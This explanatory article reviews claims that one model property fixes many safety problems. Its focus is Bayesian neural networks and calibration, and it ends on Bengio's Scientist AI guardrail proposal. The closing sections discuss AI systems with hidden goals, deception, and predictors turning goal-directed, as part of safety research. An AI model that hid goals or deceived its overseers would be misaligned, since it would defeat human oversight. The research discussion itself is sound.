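# How past claims that one model property would solve many safety problems fared

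## What these claims say and how they can be tested

A *single-fix claim* is the claim that giving a model one property will solve, or greatly ease, several separate safety problems. Researchers have made such claims about neural networks several times since the early 1990s. One appears in the title of a 2020 paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy warrants. A ReLU network is a very common type of neural network, and being Bayesian here means averaging predictions over many plausible versions of the network instead of relying on one. The abstract goes further than the title, claiming that a little of this averaging is enough for "a calibrated uncertainty", meaning confidence that a user can take at face value.

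Their theorem is narrower. It applies to networks that choose between two classes, and shows that as inputs move ever farther from the training data, the Bayesian network's confidence levels off below 100%. A network can satisfy the theorem and still be 95% sure of a wrong answer about an ordinary photograph. The title therefore covers two claims. The *narrow version* of a claim is what its theorem or experiment showed, and the *broad version* is the wider benefit that authors or readers inferred from it. Kristiadi and colleagues state both in their conclusion, where they describe, a few sentences apart, a remedy for "asymptotic overconfidence" and a condition for "good uncertainty estimates in ReLU networks". The narrow version can be true while the broad one is false, so an argument about whether "the claim" held up can't be settled until both sides say which version they mean.

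### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to each sum (in a ReLU network, negative sums become zero). The layer's outputs, called *activations*, feed the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The highest probability serves as the network's confidence. In a language model, the possible answers are the possible next fragments of text.

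Training sets the weights. The *training loss* is a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the training examples. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 10% gives about 2.3. The *gradient* is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes these slopes and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Taking the gradient with respect to the input instead of the weights shows which pixels to change to make the network do worse.

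The goal of training is *generalization*, which is good performance on examples outside the training set. A low training loss doesn't guarantee it, since a network could memorize the training examples. Engineers estimate generalization by holding back part of the data as a test set. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the generalization gap as the error rate on the whole source of data minus the error rate on the training examples. A network with 1% error in training and 6% on fresh examples has a gap of five percentage points.

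### The failures in need of a cure

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) sorts prediction errors by whether they arise on new data from the same source as the training data, on data from a changed source, or on inputs that an adversary has tampered with. It also treats lack of transparency and unreliable confidence as obstacles to safe engineering. The problems that a single property was claimed to solve come from this same set.

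An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture, and found one for every sample they tried. In one set of pictures that the network had classified correctly, changes too small to notice made it label every picture "ostrich". Other networks with different layers or different training data also misclassified many of the altered pictures, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

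*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a method that needs much less computation, a single step along the gradient with respect to the input. It changes every pixel by the same tiny amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss, and the effects add up over the thousands of pixels in a picture. On handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on altered images cut the error to 17.9%, but confidence in the remaining mistakes still averaged 81.4%. This result was a reason for caution about finding one fix for both errors and overconfidence, though it was natural to hope for one because both problems appeared in the same images.

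The problem is still open. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls even the basic case of small perturbations largely unsolved after a decade of work, and *T-VSS* (2026) describes vision-language models as highly vulnerable to such perturbations.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It occurs, for example, when a driving system trained on clear days is used in snow, or when a hospital buys a new scanner. An ordinary test set doesn't show how the model will perform after such a shift, because it comes from the same source as the training data.

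Opacity makes the other failures harder to find in advance, though it is not itself an error. A large network has billions of unlabeled weights, and a person who inspects them cannot tell why the network gave an answer. This problem remains unsolved. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic, from fully understanding networks toward safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months.

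In research on opacity, a *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is a legal citation". Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a pattern across many of them that grows stronger when the property is present.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training loss penalizes poor reconstruction and the use of too many features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the language model's score for "s" as the next token.

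### Putting a number on overconfidence

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, 90 of them should be right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 97 are right, it is underconfident by seven points.

Real models state many different confidences, so researchers need an average. *Expected calibration error* (ECE), which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) names as the most common measure in deep learning, works in three steps. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Within each bin take the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. Then average the differences, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration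 of Modern Neural Networks*,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. If the 100 answers above sit beside 300 others, given at 60% confidence and right 60% of the time, the ECE is a quarter of 20 points plus three quarters of zero, or five points.

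This number can be too low because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If half the answers in a bin have 82% confidence and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have 88% confidence and are right 78% of the time, each half is off by ten points. But the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so it adds nothing to the error. Different bins would give a different result.

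A model can also be well calibrated and know nothing. One that guesses at random on four-choice questions and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated. For such reasons, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. The random guesser scores 0.1875. The model that got 70 out of 100 answers right at 90% confidence knows far more but scores worse, at 0.25. Of the 15 language models that *ConfidenceBench* tested, five scored worse than the random guesser.

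### Four questions for every claim

The properties that researchers have proposed have little in common mathematically, but the evidence for each has to pass the same tests.

1. Does the property go with the benefit?
2. Does changing the property change the benefit?
3. Does the result survive replication with other data, other measures and stronger tests?
4. Does it survive larger models?

Most claims begin with an association, which can be real without having the cause one would guess. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that calibration error falls as models grow. The error fell because accuracy rose toward the models' median stated confidence, which hardly changed with size and stayed between 80% and 100%. The drop therefore does not show that larger models judge their own knowledge better.

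Jiang and colleagues explain why an association does not establish cause. Suppose that changing a training setting, such as the size of the steps, lowers some measured property of a network and also shrinks the generalization gap. The lower property may have shrunk the gap, or the setting may have caused both changes separately. To tell these apart, they trained more than 10,000 networks and compared ones that differed in a single setting. They illustrate this with an imaginary measure that records how many layers a network has and is otherwise random. Across all their networks, this useless measure would reach a rank correlation of 0.362 with generalization (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). When only one setting varies at a time, the average correlation drops to 0.11.

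The more direct test is to change the property itself, usually by adding a penalty for it to the training loss. This gives better evidence, but the penalty can have other effects. It can make training harder, so a failure may be weak evidence about the property, and a success may come from a side effect. The best experiments therefore change the property in more than one way.

Even a sound intervention shows causation only for the networks, data and measure used in the experiment. The measure is often the weak point. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recounts that defences against adversarial examples got high robustness scores, but the same models then consistently failed against better attacks from people who knew how the defence worked.

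Interpretability has a similar problem with missing controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a 2009 brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence until someone has run the same method on an untrained network for comparison.

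Replicating a result on many small networks does not establish that it holds for larger ones, and calibration is again an example. Guo and colleagues found that calibration error grew substantially as they made an image classifier deeper or wider, though they wrote that they could not "claim causality". The pattern no longer held generally by 2021, when *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported newer families of image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated. In 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger language model of a generation had the better Brier score in every family they tested, though some of that advantage may come from accuracy, which the Brier score also rewards. Calibration also depends on more than size. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good outputs, can make it worse, according to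 *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026).

A theorem holds for networks of any size, provided its assumptions are met. It may still be unclear whether those assumptions hold in practice and whether the guaranteed amount is large enough to matter. Jiang and colleagues observed in 2019 that almost all proven bounds on generalization error were vacuous for the networks then in use. A bound is vacuous if, for example, it guarantees only that the error rate will not exceed 100%.

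### The claims in order of date

- 1992: Bayesian uncertainty, the averaging of predictions over many settings of the weights, will cure overconfidence.
- 1997: Flat minima, settings of the weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change a little, explain why some networks generalize well.
- 2013: Disentangled representations, internal codes in which each coordinate tracks one independent factor such as colour or position, will make networks easier to read and to reuse.
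- 2013: A bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input, will guarantee stable behaviour.
- 2018: Adversarial training, which uses the worst small perturbation of each example, will also give networks features that people can interpret.
- 2019: A single change to the training method will improve several safety measures at once.
- 2022: Superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, is a common cause of opacity and fragility, so reducing it will ease both.

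## Bayesian uncertainty as a cure for overconfidence, 1992 to 2026

Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, although many other settings would fit the training data about as well. A *Bayesian neural network* averages predictions over many settings, each weighted by its probability given the data. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, David MacKay showed in experiments in 1992 that such a network's uncertainty rises in regions that the training data don't cover. In 1996 Radford Neal published a classic study of how to sample the weights accurately, but his method required so much computation that researchers could not apply it to modern networks until 25 years later.

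Hopes for Bayesian methods grew well beyond curing overconfidence. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) lists better predictions, reliable uncertainty estimates, a principled way to compare models, and support for continual learning and decision-making under uncertainty. The narrow version of the claim is a theorem about two-class networks and inputs very far from the data.

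### The posterior and the average

The calculation starts from a *prior* $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ that the engineer chooses before seeing any data. Usually it is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. The *likelihood* $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the correct answers in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights once the data have been taken into account:

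$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

For a new input $x$, the probability of an answer $y$ is an average over the posterior. In practice it is a plain average over $M$ settings drawn from it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i).$$

Suppose only three settings of a network's weights are plausible, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. On a photograph much like the training data, all three give "cat" a probability of 95%, so the average is also 95%. On a strange photograph, the first gives "cat" 99%, the second 1% and the third 90%, for a weighted average of 68%. The average is less confident than any of the three because they all fit the training data but differ on photographs unlike it.

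The confidence of an average can't exceed the average confidence of its members, so averaging lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged. Lowering confidence improves calibration if the networks are overconfident, but worsens it if they are already well calibrated. Averaging lowers confidence only where the plausible settings disagree, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that they will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Whether they do depends on the prior and the design of the network.

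### Four cheap approximations

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so nearly all of the practical work uses approximations.

The *Laplace approximation* takes a trained network and places a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) around its weights. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss rises slowly and narrow where it rises steeply, which links the method to the Bayesian argument for flat minima. *Variational inference* instead fits the Gaussian during training, adjusting a mean and a spread for each weight to bring the Gaussian as close as possible to the posterior.

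*Dropout sampling* switches off random activations at prediction time, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results. A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Its inventors presented it as a rival to Bayesian methods, but others, including Seligmann, Becker and colleagues in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), treat it as a crude Bayesian approximation because each network sits near a different peak of the posterior. Whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian affects the verdict on Bayesian methods, because they did best in several of the tests below.

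The methods differ a lot in how much memory and computation they need. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much of both as a single network, while a Gaussian over the last layer alone adds very little. In Kristiadi and colleagues' timings, predictions for a test set of small photographs took 1.7 seconds with the last-layer method instead of 1.2, against about 150 seconds for one method that covered every layer. This difference explains the appeal of being Bayesian "just a bit".

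### What the theorems cover

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's confidence toward 100%. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for each answer is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by a larger and larger number $\delta$ moves it outward along a straight line, and because there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing score pulls away from the others. If its lead over a single rival is $0.5\,\delta$, confidence is 73% at $\delta = 2$ and 99.995% at $\delta = 20$. The result assumes that no two scores have exactly the same rates of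 change in any region.

Real inputs are bounded, however, since a pixel can't be brighter than white. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence therefore can't become arbitrarily high on such inputs. Hein and colleagues also offered a non-Bayesian remedy for images, a form of training similar to adversarial training that enforces low confidence far from the data. It reduced confidence there and left the test error about the same.

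Kristiadi and colleagues then proved their result for two classes. Write $\phi$ for the activations that enter the last layer, and replace the last layer's fixed weights with a Gaussian of mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (the matrix that records its width in each direction). A standard approximation gives the averaged probability of the first class as

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

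The numerator is the ordinary score, and the denominator measures how much the plausible weights disagree about it. As the input moves outward, both grow in proportion to $\phi$, so their ratio settles down. In a case with one activation, $\mu = 2$ and a variance of 4, the ordinary network is 88% confident at $\phi = 1$ and practically certain at $\phi = 10$. The averaged one goes from 78% to 83% and then stays there. In general the confidence in the limit is at most

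$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the length of the mean vector and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the Gaussian in its narrowest direction.

The cap depends entirely on these two numbers. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 4$, it is about 0.83. With the same mean and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, it differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place. The theorem holds for both networks, but the guarantee is useful only for the first. Under the Laplace approximation, more training data tends to narrow the Gaussian and so weaken the guarantee.

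An engineer can widen the Gaussian by choosing a prior with a larger variance, but this also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. The theorem doesn't specify how large the variance should be. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it to give high confidence on ordinary validation images and low confidence on random noise, then used scaled-up noise as one of their tests. On two-class problems the method worked as the theory predicts. Plain networks were 99% to 100% confident about noise multiplied by 100, and the Bayesian ones 51% to 68%. But average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, also fell from 96% to 76%, although the method left the network's decisions unchanged.

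The theorem also does not cover problems with more than two classes, though the experiments do. In those experiments, the last-layer method gave low confidence on noise far from the training data for three of four datasets. On the fourth, MNIST's ten handwritten digits, it remained 99.9% confident. An approximation over all layers, which takes more computation, lowered that to 56%.

The largest omission is the inputs that systems receive in practice. A blurred photograph or a picture from a new camera is not far from the training data in the theorem's sense, so a limit as $\delta$ goes to infinity puts no useful bound on confidence there. Kristiadi and colleagues did find some benefit on real but unfamiliar pictures. The last-layer method reduced the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from 63% to 46% on photographs of house numbers. No theorem guarantees that improvement,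 so it has to be judged by experiment.

### Calibration on shifted data

By then, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) had already compared Bayesian and other methods in a large test on images, text, advertising clicks and DNA sequences. For photographs, the researchers trained every method on clean pictures and measured its expected calibration error on 80 distorted versions of the test set. These versions covered 16 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths.

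Their comparison included *temperature scaling*, a simple fix that divides all of a network's scores by one number, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points. The median is the error on a typical distorted set, and a quarter of the sets had errors above the upper quartile. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

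| Method (Ovadia and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | not run | not run |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
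| Dropout sampling, last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Averaging over whole networks helped a great deal. Being "a bit" Bayesian mostly did not. On CIFAR-10, the two last-layer methods were about as badly calibrated as the plain network. Neither was the Laplace approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues later used, so this is evidence against last-layer methods in general, not theirs in particular. To check whether the ensemble did better only because it was bigger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, which brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain that ten or even fifty did.

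The ranking of methods depended on the dataset, so a researcher who tested only on MNIST would have recommended the wrong one. Variational inference beat every other method under strong shift on MNIST's handwritten digits, but it was hard to get working at all on larger problems. On the advertising data, it did so badly that the researchers left it out of their main figure.

No method stayed calibrated as the shift grew. Deep ensembles again performed best on DNA sequences, where the test mixed familiar and unfamiliar bacteria. But even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

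### Cold posteriors

All of these methods only approximate the posterior, so a defender of the Bayesian claim could blame the approximation for their modest benefit and argue that the exact posterior might help much more.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. They sampled from the posterior with a method whose accuracy they checked using diagnostics borrowed from physics. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews, the average over these samples did worse than a single ordinary network. It improved once they sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power:

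$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1.$$

At a "temperature" $T$ of 1, this is the true posterior. At $T = 0.1$, it is the posterior that would result if every training example had appeared ten times and the prior were correspondingly sharper. For images, the average kept its advantage over both the true posterior and a single network down to $T = 0.0001$. Wenzel and colleagues called this the *cold posterior* effect. It is awkward for the theory because a cold posterior counts the evidence more than once, and so expresses more certainty than the data can support.

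They also found that many successful Bayesian networks in earlier papers had already used cold posteriors ($T < 1$), in one case because of a programming mistake. Part of the earlier evidence for Bayesian averaging therefore came from networks that did not use the true Bayes posterior. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at $T = 1$, and of no publicized industrial use of Bayesian neural networks as of early 2020.

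### Sampling the posterior on 512 chips

The most thorough reply was a 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues, who used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, the computationally demanding method from Neal's time. It treats the posterior as a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower, and the current weights as a ball on it. A random push sets the ball rolling, and the computer simulates its path in many tiny steps. The ball's final position becomes the next sample if it passes a test that corrects for errors in the simulation. If run for long enough, the procedure draws samples from the true posterior.

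The difficulty is running the sampler long enough. The team spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. For CIFAR-10 they ran three chains and kept 240 samples from each, with about 70,000 steps between samples, which took more than 60 million passes through the training data in total. They proposed this as a measuring instrument, not as a practical method.

On ordinary test data, the Bayesian network was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on both the image and the text tasks, and it assigned higher probability to the right answers. Its calibration error was similar to that of the other averaging methods, and the single network's was the worst. The Bayesian network also didn't need a cold posterior. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect that Wenzel and colleagues had seen to *data augmentation*, the common practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies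 of each picture. When they switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' own code, the effect disappeared. A plausible reason is that the altered copies carry extra information that the standard likelihood doesn't count, so a somewhat sharper posterior may be the right response to them.

The result saves Bayes' rule but not the practical claim, since most image classifiers do use augmentation.

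Izmailov and colleagues then tested whether low confidence could reveal unfamiliar pictures. The exact Bayesian method did slightly better than a deep ensemble, which takes less compute, but worse than a detector built for the purpose. The score is the chance that a random familiar picture gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the unfamiliar pictures were house numbers, the Bayesian network scored 0.88, the ensemble 0.85 and the detector 0.99. When they came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training pictures, the scores were 0.857, 0.853 and 0.882.

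On distorted photographs, the Bayesian network did worst of all the methods, and under heavy distortion a single ordinary network beat it. Users most need the promised benefit on inputs like these. Seligmann and colleagues mention criticism that the experiment's separate chains agree too little in their predictions, which suggests that the samples may not represent the true posterior faithfully. But the samples are probably closer to it than any earlier ones, and the failure has an explanation that doesn't depend on faulty sampling.

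### Dead pixels

The simplest case in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) is the corner pixel of an MNIST digit, which is black in every training image. Black has the value zero, so the weight attached to that pixel has no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore contain no information about the weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. As a result, the weight has a random value in each sampled network.

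The random weights do no harm as long as the corner stays black. Once noise or fog brightens it, every sampled network multiplies the brightness by its own random weight and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training avoids this problem because it includes a small penalty on large weights, which pushes a useless weight to zero, so the corner doesn't affect the network's output whatever its colour.

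The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation, such as a weighted sum of pixels that is always zero. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest "pixelate" distortion, the Bayesian network got 44% right and the ordinary network 69%, even though the Bayesian network was more than five points better on clean images. On foggy or brightened digits, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

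This failure comes from the same mechanism that was supposed to help. Weights that the data don't determine stay spread out, so the sampled networks disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which lowers confidence. MacKay's argument depends on this effect. But the spread also adds noise to predictions that an ordinary network would have got right. A doctor with a slightly noisy scan would rather have the right diagnosis than an honest "don't know".

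Izmailov and colleagues addressed this problem with a prior that gives first-layer weights a very small variance in the directions the training data never use, which improved accuracy under distortion. Cold posteriors gave only a slight benefit on average. In effect, the prior makes the network ignore whatever never varied in training. That is sensible for dead pixels but could be dangerous if one of the ignored signals is a warning light. Bayes' rule can't determine which signals are safe to ignore, because the training data provide no evidence either way.

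### Real shifts, and a first test on text

Seligmann and colleagues compared about ten Bayesian approximations, alone and in ensembles, on six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts come from real applications rather than artificial changes such as blurring a photograph by computer. The animal photographs in the test set come from new camera locations, the satellite images from other years, and the product reviews from other customers. On five of the six tasks, they used *fine-tuning*, which means adapting a network already trained on other data.

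Ensembles of image classifiers were more accurate than single models and much better calibrated, even when all members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their last layers. But when the single models were already fairly well calibrated, the ensembles tended to become underconfident. Ensembling reliably lowered confidence, as averaging mathematically implies, so its effect on calibration depended on how confident the single models were to begin with.

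The Laplace approximation's performance on one dataset was a poor guide to its performance on others. It was the best-calibrated single method on the animal photographs, but on the satellite and cell images it was less accurate than the rest and tended to be overconfident.

The ranking of methods was completely different on the two text tasks, which used DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments and predict the star ratings of reviews. Ensembles did not help, probably because all members started from the same pretrained weights and ended near the same peak of the posterior, so they hardly disagreed. Variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning and was clearly more overconfident on the reviews. Another approximation was the least confident on both tasks and was underconfident on the reviews.

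Here a Bayesian method raised accuracy under distribution shift but left overconfidence unchanged or made it worse, whereas the broad claim assumes that the two improve together. Seligmann and colleagues caution that the failure of ensembles may be specific to DistilBERT.

### Language models since then

Overconfidence is still common in much larger models, as the *ConfidenceBench* scores suggest, and part of the cause probably lies in the later stages of training. The loss used to train a model on text is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. If an answer is right 70% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 95% has an average loss of 0.93. If a later stage gives one point for each right answer and ignores confidence, both models earn 0.7 points on average, so the reward does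 not correct the second model's overconfidence. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. A possible remedy, which requires no averaging over weights, is to make the reward depend on stated confidence, for instance through the Brier score.

Averaging over weights faces two further obstacles in a model that writes text. It takes more computation, since an ensemble of five means running five models. It also averages probabilities for the next fragment of text, which are different from the probability that a claim is true. A model may give similar probabilities to starting an answer with "Paris" and with "The capital", even if nearly every answer it would write names Paris. A stated confidence such as "I am 90% sure" is also generated text, and averaging does not necessarily make it accurate.

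The DistilBERT results show that the usual method, using a handful of fine-tuned copies, can fail because the copies disagree too little. Chat models are also fine-tuned from a shared pretrained network, so the same problem may well arise with them. The results don't settle whether Bayesian fine-tuning would help at the scale of current chat models, because DistilBERT is much smaller and was choosing from a short list of labels.

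### Scientist AI

The most ambitious recent Bayesian safety proposal applies probability to statements about the world instead of to weights. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it (Booth 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that answers questions by weighing those theories. The system would predict and explain but have no goals. They propose using it for research and as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems.

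Bayesian averaging can reveal a risk that the most probable theory misses. Suppose two theories fit the evidence about a new chemical process. The first, with a probability of 95%, implies that the process is harmless. The second, with a probability of 5%, implies an even chance of a serious accident. A system that uses only the first theory would estimate no risk, while one that averages over both would estimate a 2.5% risk, which may be reason enough to stop. Researchers at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, have worked on a more cautious variant that searches for a pessimistic but still plausible theory and uses it to bound the probability of harm. They leave open how to turn the bound into a practical guardrail.

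Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the formal version. The design has three stages.

1. A first program rewrites the training text so that "someone claimed X" and "X is true" have different forms. Most text becomes a record of who claimed what. Only direct measurements, proofs and the like count as facts.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the posterior probability of any statement given others. Its training never depends on what happens in the world after it gives an answer, a condition that the paper calls *consequence invariance*.
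3. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of harm compared with staying silent. If the increase is above a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The safety argument is that dangerous Predictors are rare. To cause a serious harm that the guardrail misses, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors do that, and training does not favor them, because it never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its predictions. If a harm required 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 would be one in $10^{20}$. The paper's theorem replaces this crude calculation with assumptions about how training behaves, under which the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is small.

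The weakest assumption in the crude picture is that a network's answers are independent. They all come from the same weights, so one wrong internal feature could bias many answers in the same direction. Only experiments can measure how far real training departs from the favourable case.

The paper states other limits explicitly. Its argument does not cover deliberate misuse or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The program for the first stage exists only as a list of requirements. Safety is also relative to the posterior rather than the truth, so even a perfect Predictor will miss a hazard that nothing in the data or the prior indicates.

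Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because it would come closer to the one correct posterior. In the older experiments on neural-network weights, the most computationally intensive approximation ever made came closer to the posterior than methods that used much less computing power, but did worse on distorted pictures. The comparison isn't exact, since a posterior over statements has no dead pixels. But for some questions the data will still provide no evidence, so the answer will depend on the prior. Those questions are likely to include the unprecedented dangers that a guardrail is meant to prevent.

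In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that high confidence from such a system could be trusted, and that the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.) Whether the system lies depends on how it is trained, but trustworthy confidence also requires a good prior and enough data, which honesty can't supply.

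The broad version of the claim has spread faster than the narrow one. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that AI systems without hidden goals are possible. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, introduced the idea as a way to make AI that is honest, cannot deceive and will never go rogue. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", though it adds that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

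According to Wiblin, some critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and others expect it to arrive too late because leading models improve so quickly and cost so much to match. Wiblin also doubted Bengio's suggestion that the design might be more capable than current ones, reasoning that if it were, companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that companies don't yet understand the proposal and that competition keeps them focused on small changes to their current methods.

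An older objection applies to predictors in general. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed reasoning is so general. A commenter answered that real predictors are built by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, and contain no agent trying to make its forecasts come true. Consequence invariance removes the reward for steering the world, but the objection is about which kind of model fits the data best. In response, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives plausibility arguments that a system can be capable without being goal-directed, and their 2025 paper argues that the prior will favour honest theories with no hidden agendas.

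A prediction can also change what it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank's collapse starts a run on the bank. The 2025 paper proposes asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts, but the system's answer may be wrong for the actual world, where people read the forecast.

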